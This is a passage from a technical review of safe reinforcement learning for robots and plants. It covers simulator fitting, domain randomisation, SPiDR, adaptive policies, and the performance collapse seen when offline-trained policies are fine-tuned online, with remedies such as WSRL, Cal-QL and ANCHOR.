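Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, warn against treating task success as direct evidence of safety, and the same caution applies to a simulator that predicts success well. Such a simulator can help identify which policies are more likely to succeed, and it can reveal kinds of unsafe behaviour. For example, one policy knocked an object over before opening the drawer, both in simulation and on the real arm. But estimating how often a robot will break a limit requires physical runs, including runs in changed scenes.

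### Fitting the simulator and varying it

System identification narrows the reality gap by fitting the simulator to measurements. Engineers send the robot a known series of commands and record its motion. They run the same commands in the simulator and adjust its physical parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, to minimise the prediction error:

$$\hat\xi=\arg\min_{\xi}\sum_t\big\|s_{t+1}-f_\xi(s_t,a_t)\big\|^2.$$

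Here ξ is the list of parameters and f_ξ(s_t, a_t) is the simulator's prediction of the next state. The engineers then check the fitted simulator against recordings they did not use for fitting. Chervonyi and colleagues similarly fitted their chiller equations to plant measurements.

A simulator can closely match a robot's recorded motion and still have the wrong parameters. For example, the recordings might show an arm moving freely. Its acceleration depends on the motor's force divided by the arm's mass, so a model with half the true force and half the true mass fits perfectly. But that model predicts half the true force when the arm presses against a person. Fitting also can't add an effect that the equations leave out, such as a drop in battery voltage.

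Domain randomisation trains the policy on many versions of the simulator because the parameters are uncertain. Engineers choose a range for each parameter and draw random values from it, giving perhaps thousands of slightly different simulated robots. The policy runs on all of them in parallel, and training maximises its average return. If the friction coefficient varies between 0.5 and 0.9, a stride that needs 0.7 will slip on many of the simulated floors, so the policy learns a gentler one. A range that is too narrow may exclude the real values, while a very wide one can make the policy too cautious to do the task well.

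This training can include a safety limit. Each step then has a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the average return while keeping the average total cost at or below a limit d. A policy can meet this limit on average but exceed it on some robots. If d is 10, and the policy's total cost is 2 on half of the simulated robots and 18 on the other half, it meets the limit. On a real robot that resembles the second half, it would exceed the limit by 8.

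### SPiDR: a penalty for disagreement

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that domain randomisation can fail even if every simulator is close to reality. In the paper's example, a policy chooses between two actions, each of which may lead to a state that brings both reward and cost. For instance, action A might lead there 60% of the time in every simulator and action B 50%, while on the real system the figures are 70% and 60%. If the cost limit allows the policy to reach that state at most 60% of the time, training selects A, because it earns more and just meets the limit. On the real system, A then breaks the limit. Changing the mix of simulators doesn't help, since they all share the same error.

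Their remedy starts from a bound on the real cost. Let C(π) be the expected discounted sum of costs under policy π. Then

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\le \mathbb E_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{\xi}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)}\big[D_\xi(s,a)\big].$$

The first term is the average cost in the simulators. D_ξ(s, a) is the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of next states that simulator ξ predicts and the distribution that the real system would produce. This is the least average distance by which one distribution has to move to become the other. L_C is the fastest rate at which future cost can change as the state changes. The factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99, converts an error in one step into an error over the whole future. Small errors in each step can therefore use up a large part of the cost limit.

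Nobody can calculate D_ξ before the robot has run, so As and colleagues estimate it from disagreement among simulators. Luo and colleagues used disagreement among copies of a critic in a similar way for the chiller plant. Training works as follows:

1. Draw a set of simulators with different parameters and run the policy in each, as in ordinary domain randomisation.
2. At every step, give the same state and action to n further simulators and collect their predictions of the next state.
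3. Calculate the variance of the predictions for each component of the state, such as a joint angle or a speed, and add the variances to get v(s, a).
4. Replace the cost c(s, a) with c(s, a) + λv(s, a), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
5. Train the policy to maximise its average return while keeping the average penalised cost below d.

If the simulators make different predictions about whether a fast turn will tip the robot over, the turn receives a high penalty, even if most of them predict no fall. The policy then learns to turn more slowly or somewhere else.

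A policy that meets the limit on penalised cost in simulation is guaranteed to meet the original limit on the real system if, in every state and for every action, the penalty is at least γL_C/(1 − γ) times the worst gap between any simulator and reality. The guarantee also assumes that future cost changes smoothly with the state, that the gap is finite, and that some policy can meet the stricter limit. Like the limit itself, it applies to the expected total cost, not to every run.

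The weakest step is using disagreement in place of the true gap. A second theorem bounds the gap, with high probability, by a multiple of v plus two terms, one for the mismatch between the simulators and reality and one that shrinks as n grows. The theorem assumes that the real system is close to the average simulator and that the simulators' predictions never agree too closely. But close agreement on a wrong prediction is the most dangerous case. If every simulator leaves out the battery, they may all predict a torque that the real motor can't deliver, and the penalty will be close to zero. Only a failure detector on the running robot might catch that. A safe value for λ also depends on the unknown gap, so in practice engineers have to choose it by judgement and testing.

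As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Each policy was trained only in simulation, then given five trials on the car or ten on the Go1. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both real machines. The SPiDR policies stayed within it on both. On the car they also earned more reward, because the other policies drove faster and often overshot the target. On the Go1, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot.

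On the Go1, the SPiDR policies transferred at the first attempt and completed every trial without falling. Policies trained with RAMU, an earlier method for robust and safe reinforcement learning, followed the commands in only 12% of trials with its default settings and fell in the rest. Aljalbout and colleagues also credit transfer from simulation with a key role in drone-racing policies that beat human champions. The Go1 sample is small, though. Training used five random seeds, so ten trials per policy would make 50 trials, and 50 trials without a fall are still compatible with a fall rate of up to about 6%.

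On three simulated tasks, eight or more simulators in the comparison were enough to keep the cost within its limit, and using up to 32 added little to the training time.

### Adapting to the first real data

Domain randomisation produces a policy that has to suit every robot in the range, whereas an adaptive policy can use its first real experience to identify which kind of robot it is controlling. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) does this with a second network, an encoder. During training in many simulators, the encoder learns to turn a set of recorded steps into a short list of numbers, z, which describes the environment. The policy takes z as an extra input, so at the same speed and distance it can, for example, brake on ice but not yet on a dry road.

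When deployment begins, the policy has no real data, so it starts with a default guess for z. The encoder improves this guess as it receives data from real steps. Updating the guess changes an input to the policy, whereas constrained learning on the live system changes the policy itself.

Suppose the policy would meet the cost limit d if it had the correct value, z*. After N real steps, it has an estimate ẑ_N instead, and its expected cost satisfies

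$$J_c\le d+L_c\,\varepsilon(N),\qquad \varepsilon(N)=\mathbb E\big\|\hat z_N-z^*\big\|.$$

ε(N) is the average error in the estimate, and L_c is the fastest rate at which the expected cost can change with z. If the limit is 10, L_c is 20 and the average error is 0.1, the expected cost is at most 12. When further data halve the error, the bound falls to 11.

The possible excess is largest in the first steps, so Han and Feng make the policy more cautious at the start. Their critic predicts the whole distribution of future costs as well as the average. At first, the policy judges each action by the upper part of that distribution, for example the worst quarter of outcomes. The limit holds if this caution reduces the expected cost by at least L_cε(N). As the estimate of z improves, the policy needs less caution and can consider more of the distribution. Han and Feng use simulations beforehand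 to measure how quickly the error shrinks and how much each level of caution reduces the cost.

The argument assumes that the real system lies within the range of the training simulators and stays the same during deployment. It also doesn't cover the policy's first real steps, because the theorem shows that a sufficient level of caution exists only after some minimum number of them. During those steps, safety depends on the calibration in simulation.

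Han and Feng tested the method on a navigation task with hazards and on a driving task. Both deployments were simulated, in 64 new environments with conditions unlike those in training. On the navigation task, where the cost limit was 10, domain randomisation had a cost of 35.9 and a reward of 83. Their method had a cost of 8.9 and a reward of 50, while SPiDR slightly exceeded the limit, with a cost of 11.2 and a reward of 43. On the driving task, where the limit was 20, domain randomisation had a cost of 21.6, their method 16.8 and SPiDR 18.5. When Han and Feng removed the cautious start on the navigation task, the cost began above the limit and fell as data arrived, as the bound would suggest. These costs are all simulated, and ManiGuard's physical runs give good reason not to assume that they would be the same on a real vehicle.

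## Why performance can collapse when online learning begins

Unlike Han and Feng's method, online fine-tuning changes the policy's network, and the policy often gets much worse before it improves. In some experiments the success rate fell from 70% to zero within the first 100,000 steps. In most of these experiments the "live" environment was the same simulator that had produced the log, so a reality gap can't explain the drop. The cause must be the switch from offline to online training.

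### How one low score spreads

When online learning begins, the policy reaches states and actions that are not in the log. A pessimistic critic has assigned them low scores, and these scores now become training targets for other actions.

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a kettle. In state s it takes a good action a and arrives in state s′, which differs slightly from anything in the log. It gets no immediate reward because the task isn't finished. The true value of continuing from s′ is 10 and the discount factor is 0.99, so a is worth 9.9, and the critic currently scores it correctly. But the critic has never seen the action that the policy would take in s′, and pessimistic training has pushed its score down to 2. The new target for a is

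$$y = 0 + 0.99\times 2 = 1.98 \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad 0 + 0.99\times 10 = 9.9.$$

Training moves the score of a towards 1.98. If the critic scores another action in s at 3, that action now ranks above a, even if its true value is only 1.

A single update usually moves a score only part of the way to its target. If each update closes a tenth of the gap, the score of action a drops below 3 after 20 updates. Those updates can happen quickly because the store of live data is tiny at first, so training draws the same few steps repeatedly.

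Once the actor switches to the rival, the error spreads to the action that led to s, whose target falls from about 9.8 (0.99 × 9.9) to about 3 (0.99 × 3). The rival may also take the arm into states even less like the log, where scores are lower still. If the pessimism penalty stays on during fine-tuning, it keeps pushing down the scores of actions missing from the small live record. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) call this a downward spiral in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*.

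Live experience corrects scores that are too high more reliably than scores that are too low, because a policy avoids actions it underrates and so collects no evidence against their low scores. In the example, the policy may return to action a after learning that the rival action is worth only 1. But the score of a stays near 1.98 until the arm gets from s′ to a reward. If the reward comes only when the task is complete and the policy no longer completes it, nothing raises the scores again.

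### The kitchen experiments

Zhou and colleagues studied the performance drop on kitchen-partial, a benchmark task in which a simulated robot arm has to complete four subtasks, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. They pretrained policies with three methods. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is the pessimistic method of Kumar and colleagues. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns values using only the actions in the log. Cal-QL is a version of CQL whose penalty stops lowering a score once the score is below a reference value estimated from logged returns.

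CQL, IQL and Cal-QL all worked as intended with offline replay, which mixes the old logged data into the training batches during online fine-tuning. Without replay, CQL and IQL fell to a success rate of nearly 0% as soon as fine-tuning began and did not recover. Cal-QL also fell, then recovered, but struggled to improve on its pretrained level.

Zhou and colleagues use "unlearning" for a drop in performance at the start of fine-tuning from which the policy may recover. They use "forgetting" for a loss of the pretrained behaviour so severe that recovery is nearly impossible. All three methods showed unlearning, but only CQL and IQL also showed forgetting.

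The researchers fine-tuned Cal-QL with 0%, 5%, 10% or 25% offline data in each batch to find out what replaying that data was preventing. The less offline data they used, the more the critic's error on that data grew, while its error on the new data stayed small at every percentage. CQL and IQL behaved similarly.

"Error" here means the gap between a score and its training target, so a small error doesn't show that the score is right. In the kettle example, the error is zero once training has moved the score of a to 1.98, even though the true value is 9.9. An engineer who watched only the training error on live data could miss the problem.

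The results for IQL fit this explanation less well. Zhou and colleagues describe IQL as not conservative at all, yet its scores on live data also sank and its policy also collapsed. Collapse therefore doesn't require a deliberate pessimism penalty, since the critic can underestimate unfamiliar actions for other reasons.

Some unlearning may be unavoidable. Zhou and colleagues point out that when reward depends sharply on the exact action, a small change in the policy can cause a large change in return. A robot that misses a hole by a few millimetres when inserting a peg fails completely, even though it has kept almost all of its skill. They therefore also judge forgetting by how far the policy and critic have moved from their pretrained versions, and by how quickly performance recovers.

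### Slowing the critic did not prevent the collapse

If rapid change in the critic causes the collapse, then slowing that change should prevent it. Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, tested this on four simulated robot tasks, fine-tuning without offline replay. They added a penalty to the critic's training loss:

$$\alpha_{\text{KL}}\;D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{softmax}\,Q_{\text{offline}}(s,\cdot)\;\big\|\;\text{softmax}\,Q_{\text{online}}(s,\cdot)\big).$$

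The softmax function turns the scores of the actions in a state into proportions that add up to 1, with higher scores getting larger shares. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current critic's proportions have moved from the pretrained critic's. A larger α_KL slowed the critic's drift, but success still collapsed.

The result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the downward spiral. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the penalty doesn't change when the scores of all actions in a state fall equally. But it does discourage changes in relative scores, such as a good action's score dropping from 9.9 to below its rival's 3, and these changes should be what drives the actor away from good actions.

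But a critic that changes slowly can still be inaccurate. If the pretrained critic already overrates a bad action in the states the policy reaches online, holding the critic near its starting point preserves that error. The experiment is therefore good evidence that fast critic drift isn't the whole explanation, but much weaker evidence that the critic doesn't contribute to the collapse. Cho and colleagues say they haven't ruled out critic instability as a contributing cause.

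They also checked whether the critic's scores could warn of a collapse. One measure was the share of states in which the current critic preferred the new policy's action but the critic at the end of fine-tuning preferred the pretrained policy's action. The other was how much the critic changed from step to step. Neither measure tracked the collapses consistently across tasks. Sometimes a measure rose without a collapse, and sometimes the policy collapsed with no clear rise. These tests used only three random seeds. The first measure also uses the final critic to determine which action was better, and that critic could be wrong too, especially after a run that never fully recovered.

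In an earlier, related test, Zhou and colleagues froze the actor for the first 10,000 or 30,000 live steps and trained only the critic, so that it could adjust before the policy changed. Performance still dipped once the actor resumed training, possibly because a frozen actor produces data only about its own actions, so the critic's scores for other actions remain guesses. In the experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues, where two agents learned from the same stream of data, the agent that never chose the actions had the same difficulty.

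### A policy that copies its own recent actions

The actor's training can also cause a collapse. Many offline methods add a behaviour-cloning term to keep the policy close to the log. If an engineer discards the log but leaves the term in, the policy starts to copy its own recent actions.

Suppose a network proposes actions A and B equally often in some state. The system draws four proposals and takes the one the critic scores highest. If the critic scores A slightly higher, the system takes B only when all four proposals are B, which happens about 6% of the time. A network that clones the new data will propose B 6% of the time. After another round, the system takes B about once in 65,000 visits. If the critic later scores B higher, B will almost never be among the proposals.

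In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) tested continued cloning with three methods on 35 simulated tasks. Their policies were flow models, networks that turn random noise into actions and can represent several different good actions for the same state. Without the old data, continued cloning lowered performance for all three methods, in many cases severely. Varying the weight of the cloning term from 0.1 to 10 times the default didn't prevent the collapse.

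Within the first 100,000 live steps, the networks became much worse at reproducing held-out actions from the old log. The layer nearest the output started to change much sooner, after 1,000 to 10,000 steps. The actions became less varied, both between states and within a single state. The critic, which now received a narrow range of data, also deteriorated, with a smaller gap between its scores for actions from the best fifth of runs and those from the worst fifth.

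Islam and colleagues tested an alternative explanation, that the optimiser was still using running averages from offline training. Resetting those averages left success at zero in each of six collapsed configurations. Turning off the cloning term raised success substantially. On a task with two cubes, success after a million live steps was 85% when cloning stopped at the start and 40% when it never stopped. On a football task with a four-legged robot, the figures were 71% and 19%.

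Cloning isn't the only cause of collapse. The performance of ReBRAC, an older method whose policy chooses actions around a single average, fell to zero whether or not the researchers turned cloning off. The same happened when they replaced the flow model in one of the three flow-based methods with a similarly simple policy.

### What remains disputed

Zhou and colleagues trace the collapse to the critic, whose low targets drive the actor away from good actions. Islam and colleagues argue that the actor's range of actions narrows first, and the critic then deteriorates for lack of varied data. Because each network trains on what the other produces, a plot of both getting worse isn't enough to tell which one caused the decline.

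Neither continued cloning nor critic error explains every case. CQL collapsed in the kitchen even though its actor has no cloning term. Critic error alone doesn't explain Islam and colleagues' results, because their policies improved when cloning stopped, even though the critics still had to adjust to live data without the old log. In one of these methods, the critic could choose only among actions proposed by the frozen pretrained network. This suggests that a critic's mistakes are most harmful when the actor is free to follow them. Cho and colleagues' remedy, which holds the actor near the pretrained policy, relies on a similar idea.

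The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Cho and colleagues measure the drop from the starting success rate to the lowest rate in the first 100,000 steps, which doesn't distinguish unlearning from forgetting. Zhou and colleagues accept that performance may dip and mainly want the policy to recover quickly. An intervention could prevent forgetting without changing the dip.

Researchers could test this more directly in a simulator. They could run the policy many times from each state to measure the true value of its actions, then train the actor on those values instead of the critic's scores. If the policy still collapsed, critic error could not be the cause. None of these papers reports such a test, and Cho and colleagues list separating actor drift from critic error as future work.

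### How far performance falls

Cho and colleagues' results show how much the outcome varies after the initial drop. The table gives average success rates over five runs, all without offline replay. The lowest rate is the starting rate minus the reported drop. Zhou and colleagues' method, WSRL, removes the pessimism penalty during fine-tuning.

| Task | Method | Start | Lowest in first 100,000 steps | After 400,000 steps |
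|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen-partial | CQL | 70% | 0% | 44% |
| kitchen-partial | Cal-QL | 68% | 0% | 70% |
| kitchen-partial | WSRL | 73% | 5% | 93% |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | CQL | 58% | 0% | 81% |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | IQL | 89% | 6% | 33% |
| AntMaze, large, "diverse" data | CQL | 26% | 5% | 92% |
| AntMaze, large, "play" data | CQL | 28% | 12% | 95% |
| AntMaze, large, "diverse" data | WSRL | 24% | 17% | 68% |

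On kitchen-partial, the success rates of CQL and WSRL initially dropped by almost the same amount, but WSRL's final success rate was more than twice CQL's. The size of the initial drop is therefore a poor predictor of a policy's final performance.

CQL's partial recovery to 44% also differs from Zhou and colleagues' result, in which CQL never recovered. Cho and colleagues used larger training batches and additional critics, and collected 5,000 steps with the pretrained policy before they began updating it. Such details, and the length of training, can evidently affect whether a collapse counts as forgetting.

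In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. The "diverse" log covers almost every location, so the policy should meet fewer unfamiliar states than in the kitchen. CQL still suffered unlearning, although its performance later rose far above its starting level. WSRL's performance fell by only 7 percentage points on the same data, with a standard error of 4.

A drop that small may not be real, because the lowest of several noisy test scores is usually below the true success rate. If a policy with a constant 24% success rate were tested ten times, with 50 attempts per test, its lowest score would on average be about 9 points below its true rate. Averaging over several training runs wouldn't remove this bias, because the lowest score is taken from each run before averaging. WSRL's result on the wide-coverage data is therefore compatible with no unlearning, but this bias can't explain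 a fall from 70% to zero.

### How long recovery takes

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports recovery times for HiP3. This method trains a pool of policies offline, some more pessimistic than others, and chooses among them at each live step. During fine-tuning, it keeps no offline data but also trains in a learned model of the environment.

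The tests used two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah. For each robot, one log came from an untrained policy ("random") and one from the training history of a moderately good policy ("replay"). Some live environments matched the one where the log was recorded, while others had stronger gravity, more friction, added noise and a different reward. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Each row covers three runs.

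| Robot and log | Live environment | Average lowest score | Median steps to recover | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | same | 33.2 | 8,000 | 7,000–9,000 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | same | 46.6 | 11,000 | 7,000–18,000 |
| Hopper, random | same | 14.5 | 24,000 | 15,000–31,000 |
| Hopper, replay | same | 43.0 | 18,000 | 12,000–28,000 |
| HalfCheetah, random | changed | 27.0 | 7,000 | 6,000–10,000 |
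| HalfCheetah, replay | changed | 39.3 | 9,000 | 7,000–12,000 |
| Hopper, random | changed | 11.2 | 26,000 | 13,000–38,000 |
| Hopper, replay | changed | 27.7 | 17,000 | 10,000–24,000 |

Across all 24 runs, the median recovery took 12,000 steps. Eighteen runs recovered within 20,000 steps, and all 24 recovered within 38,000. Hopper generally had larger drops than HalfCheetah and took about twice as long to recover, perhaps partly because a fall ends an episode in Hopper but not in HalfCheetah. Changing the environment made little difference to recovery times.

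Recovery was probably slower than these figures suggest. A run counted as recovered the first time its test score returned to the starting level, so one lucky test was enough. The step count also leaves out the live trials that HiP3 uses to choose its starting policies. With a pool of 100 policies and up to 500 steps for each, those trials could take 50,000 steps, more than the slowest recovery.

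Recovery can take much longer. Su, Luo and Zhang (2025) fine-tuned Hopper policies with IQL in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*. Performance dropped sharply at the start and recovered later. With the original budgets of 400,000 and 450,000 steps, the average final score was still slightly below the starting score, though the differences were within the statistical noise. By the end of a million steps, performance had passed its starting level.

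Those runs did use offline replay. In one version, the offline data contained a million steps, so after 10,000 live steps it still made up 99% of the replay buffer. Offline replay prevented the collapse in Zhou and colleagues' kitchen experiment, but it evidently doesn't prevent every initial drop in performance.

Some of the Hopper drop may have little to do with live learning. Su and colleagues started fine-tuning from the best of several saved policies, chosen by running each one in the simulator. In a separate comparison on Hopper, the best saved policy scored 112 on average and the last one scored 81, so performance was already fluctuating during offline training. Further training from an unusually good point would tend to lower the score even without live data.

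### What 12,000 steps means in time

A robot arm may act ten times a second, but the chiller plant in Luo and colleagues' study received new settings every five minutes. The same number of steps would take 3,000 times as long in the plant.

| Live steps | Ten actions a second | One action every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 (median HiP3 recovery) | 20 minutes | about 6 weeks |
| 38,000 (slowest HiP3 recovery) | about 1 hour | about 19 weeks |
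| 100,000 (period in which Cho and colleagues measured the drop) | just under 3 hours | about 11 months |
| 1,000,000 (extended Hopper runs) | 28 hours | 9.5 years |

Real robots also need time between attempts. Zhou and colleagues ran a physical arm at ten actions a second, and 5,000 steps took 11 minutes instead of the 8 it would have taken without pauses. At that pace, 12,000 steps would take about 26 minutes.

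The table gives a sense of scale, not a forecast for any particular robot or plant. The recovery times come from simulated robots, which start over with each attempt. Operators can't reset a cooling plant, and they would probably take back control long before six weeks of poor performance had passed. The five minutes between actions in a slow plant leave time for extra training on existing data, but Cho and colleagues found that more critic updates per live step didn't reliably prevent the collapse.

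## Fine-tuning that stays close to the tested policy

The remedies for an early collapse all limit how far fine-tuning can move the system from its state before launch. Engineers can keep training on the old log, preserve the critic's scores, or keep the policy itself close to the tested one. Some of these methods still allow a sharp drop at the start, and those that prevent it often slow later learning.

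### Replaying the old log

Offline replay draws a fixed share of every training batch from the old log and the rest from live experience. Half is a common share, although Zhou and colleagues used a quarter on their kitchen tasks. If the whole log and the live data instead share one store, a large log can crowd out new experience for a long time, as it did in the Hopper runs of Su and colleagues.

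Replay keeps the critic's error on logged data small, but this doesn't reliably protect performance. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned policies on four tasks with and without replay. When they removed the pessimism penalty, the success rate fell early by an average of 50 percentage points with replay and 51 without. Replay did help later, raising final success from 67% to 85%. With both replay and the penalty, the early drop shrank to 40 points, but final success was only 75%.

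Zhou and colleagues also found that, in the long term, Cal-QL with replay improved more slowly than a method that replayed the same log but started with untrained networks. They attribute this to continued pessimistic training on old data. Replay also requires operators to keep the log, which storage costs, privacy rules or licences may prevent. If the plant has changed since the log was made, half of every batch describes its earlier behaviour.

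### Correcting the critic before the policy moves

As in the kettle example, a pessimistic critic can score a good action so low that a worse one ends up with a higher score. Suppose the pretrained policy's action is worth 10 but the critic scores it at 2, and the robot tries another action worth 4. Once the critic learns to score the new action at 4, the actor switches to it, even though it is worse.

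Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, put a floor under the penalty. They replace the pessimistic part of the critic's loss with

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\big)\big]-\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

V^μ(s) is the value of a reference policy μ, normally the controller that produced the log. Once a score falls below V^μ(s), the maximum no longer depends on it, so the penalty stops pushing it down. If the old controller's value in the example is 6, the penalty stops lowering the score near 6, and the action worth 4 no longer looks better.

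The floor protects only against actions that are worse than the reference. An action worth 7 could still replace the one worth 10, and a log from a poor controller gives a very low floor. The method also needs an estimate of V^μ. For a task that ends, engineers can add up the recorded rewards from each state to the end of the episode. Zhou and colleagues left Cal-QL out of their tests on walking robots because the logs for those tests don't contain complete returns. A cooling plant that runs continuously would pose the same problem, so its engineers would have to fit a model of the old controller's returns.

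Cal-QL outperformed earlier methods on 9 of the 11 benchmark tasks that Nakamoto and colleagues tried, but it also replayed the logged data during fine-tuning. When Cho and colleagues tested it without replay, its performance dropped early on by an average of 34.5 points, only slightly less than CQL's 38.5.

Zhou and colleagues' own method, WSRL, fine-tunes without the offline data. For the first 5,000 live steps, the pretrained policy acts while both it and the critic stay frozen. Both then train on live data alone, with four critic updates per step and no pessimism penalty. This warm-up fills the replay buffer with states that the pretrained policy visits and the critic scores reasonably well, so early training targets are less likely to be far too low.

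The relevance of the warm-up data matters more than its amount. Warm-up steps with random actions helped little. Steps drawn from the old log worked about as well as a live warm-up on the robot-hand tasks but much worse in AntMaze, where much of the log covers other parts of the maze. A live warm-up of 1,000 steps sometimes made later training unstable, while one of 20,000 steps slowed improvement on a kitchen task.

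During the warm-up, the system runs exactly the policy that engineers tested, so the risk is the same as with any frozen policy. However, the warm-up delays fine-tuning, since 5,000 steps at one action every five minutes take more than 17 days.

Zhou and colleagues tried WSRL on a physical arm that had to insert a plastic block with pegs into a frame. The pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After the warm-up and 7 minutes of learning, it succeeded in all 20. A competing method that started with an untrained policy but replayed the same log succeeded in none after 50 minutes. Twenty successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The scores before and after also don't show how many attempts failed during those 7 minutes.

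OPT, from Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, adds a second critic. The frozen policy first collects some live steps, and the new critic trains on these and the log before the policy changes. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{log}}(\psi)+L_{\text{live}}\big(\psi-\eta\nabla L_{\text{log}}(\psi)\big),$$

where ψ stands for the new critic's weights and η for the size of a training step. The second term is the error on live data after a trial step of training on the log. It favours weights for which learning from the log also reduces the live error. During fine-tuning, the actor then maximises a weighted average of the two critics' scores.

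Shin and colleagues added OPT to two existing algorithms and report an average improvement of 30%. On nine tasks with simulated running and hopping robots, the total score rose from 752 to 939. Almost half of that gain came from one task, where the original algorithm scored 0.1 and OPT scored 88. These scores were measured at the end of fine-tuning, so they are evidence of better learning but not of a safer start. OPT also keeps using the log during fine-tuning, so it has the same storage requirement as replay.

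### Keeping the old policy's actions available

A network that keeps cloning its own recent behaviour can lose most of its range of actions. Islam and colleagues therefore freeze the cloned network when the log is no longer available. In the simplest version, only the critic learns, and it chooses among actions the frozen network proposes. This preserves the pretrained range of behaviour but excludes any better action outside it. Islam and colleagues expect the network may eventually have to adapt if the environment changes a lot.

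Freezing works best from the start. On the two-cube task, stopping the cloning immediately gave the 85% success rate reported earlier, compared with 71% when it stopped after 200,000 live steps and 53% after 500,000. When cloning continued, a warm-up of 25,000 steps also prevented a complete collapse, but freezing still led to much higher success.

The frozen network has to keep influencing the actions. In another version, a separate actor learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly and that stay close to the frozen network's. When Islam and colleagues removed the term that keeps the actor close to the frozen network, success fell to zero.

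Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, instead keep a complete copy of the old policy and let it compete with the new one. They first run the cloned policy for a few episodes to estimate the value of its actions, and they freeze that estimate. At every later step, both policies propose an action. The robot takes the old policy's action if

$$\hat Q_{\text{old}}(s,a_{\text{old}})>Q_{\text{new}}(s,a_{\text{new}}),$$

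and otherwise takes the new one. Unlike a frozen set of proposals, this rule allows entirely new actions. Its weak point is the new critic, because an untried action with too high a score will win the comparison.

Dodeja and colleagues used the method on physical robots for tasks such as pipe assembly. It learned in one to two hours, reached success rates of up to 100% and improved on the cloned policy by a factor of up to 3.75. They kept a cloning term in the actor's training. The term sometimes prevented perfect success, but they considered it crucial for safe, smooth movement on real robots.

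### ANCHOR: a temporary penalty for leaving the old policy

Cho and colleagues' method, ANCHOR, lets the policy change but charges it for moving away from the pretrained version. The actor maximises

$$\mathbb E_{s,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_t(s,a)\big]-\beta_t\,\mathbb E_{s}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],\qquad \beta_t=\beta_0\max\Big(1-\frac{t}{T},\,0\Big).$$

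Here π is the policy under training, π₀ is the pretrained policy, Q_t is the current critic and t counts the steps since the warm-up. The states come from live data, so the method doesn't need the log. The weight β_t starts at β₀ and falls linearly to zero over T steps. In the main tests, β₀ was between 0.2 and 1, and T was between 40,000 and 160,000.

If the actor could solve this problem exactly, it would choose each action with a probability proportional to

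$$\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(Q_t(s,a)/\beta_t\big).$$

Suppose the pretrained policy takes action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, and the critic scores B one point higher. With β at 1, B's share rises to 23%. With β at 0.2, it rises to 94%. The anchor therefore limits the effect of small errors in the critic, but not of large ones. If the critic overrated B by ten points, the policy would choose B more than 99.9% of the time even with β at 1.

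Cho and colleagues compared ANCHOR with six other methods on six tasks, without replay and with five runs per method. The table shows the results for ANCHOR, WSRL and Cal-QL. The drop again covers the first 100,000 steps, here in percentage points, and "final" is the success rate after 400,000 steps. The kitchen-mixed log contains only incomplete demonstrations. In the door task, a robot hand has to turn a handle.

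| Task | ANCHOR start | ANCHOR drop | ANCHOR final | WSRL drop | WSRL final | Cal-QL drop | Cal-QL final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, "diverse" data | 33% | 10 | 97% | 7 | 68% | 17 | 97% |
| AntMaze, "play" data | 29% | 11 | 96% | 20 | 95% | 16 | 90% |
| kitchen-partial | 70% | 6 | 100% | 68 | 93% | 68 | 70% |
| kitchen-mixed | 47% | 3 | 81% | 42 | 72% | 52 | 45% |
| Door | 26% | 26 | 100% | 31 | 80% | 21 | 19% |
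| Pen | 69% | 14 | 100% | 52 | 97% | 33 | 94% |
| Average | 45.7% | 11.7 | 95.7% | 36.7 | 84.2% | 34.5 | 69.2% |

ANCHOR had the smallest average drop and the highest average final success. Its advantage over WSRL at the start came almost entirely from the two kitchen tasks and the pen task, where its pretrained policy was strongest. In the mazes, the two methods' drops differed only within statistical noise.

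On the kitchen tasks, the anchor lasted 160,000 steps, so it still had more than a third of its initial strength when the 100,000-step measurement ended. Over the full 400,000 steps, ANCHOR's drop was 22 points on kitchen-mixed and 15 on kitchen-partial, compared with 3 and 6 in the shorter measurement. Some of this increase may be chance, because the lowest score tends to be lower when there are more tests. But part of the drop may have come later, once the anchor had weakened. ANCHOR still dropped less than WSRL on both tasks over the longer period.

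Tuning also helped ANCHOR's results. For each task, Cho and colleagues chose the best settings from 18 possible combinations, while the other methods mostly kept their published settings. They found similar results with moderately different anchor settings, but an operator can't launch a policy on a real machine 18 times to find the best settings.

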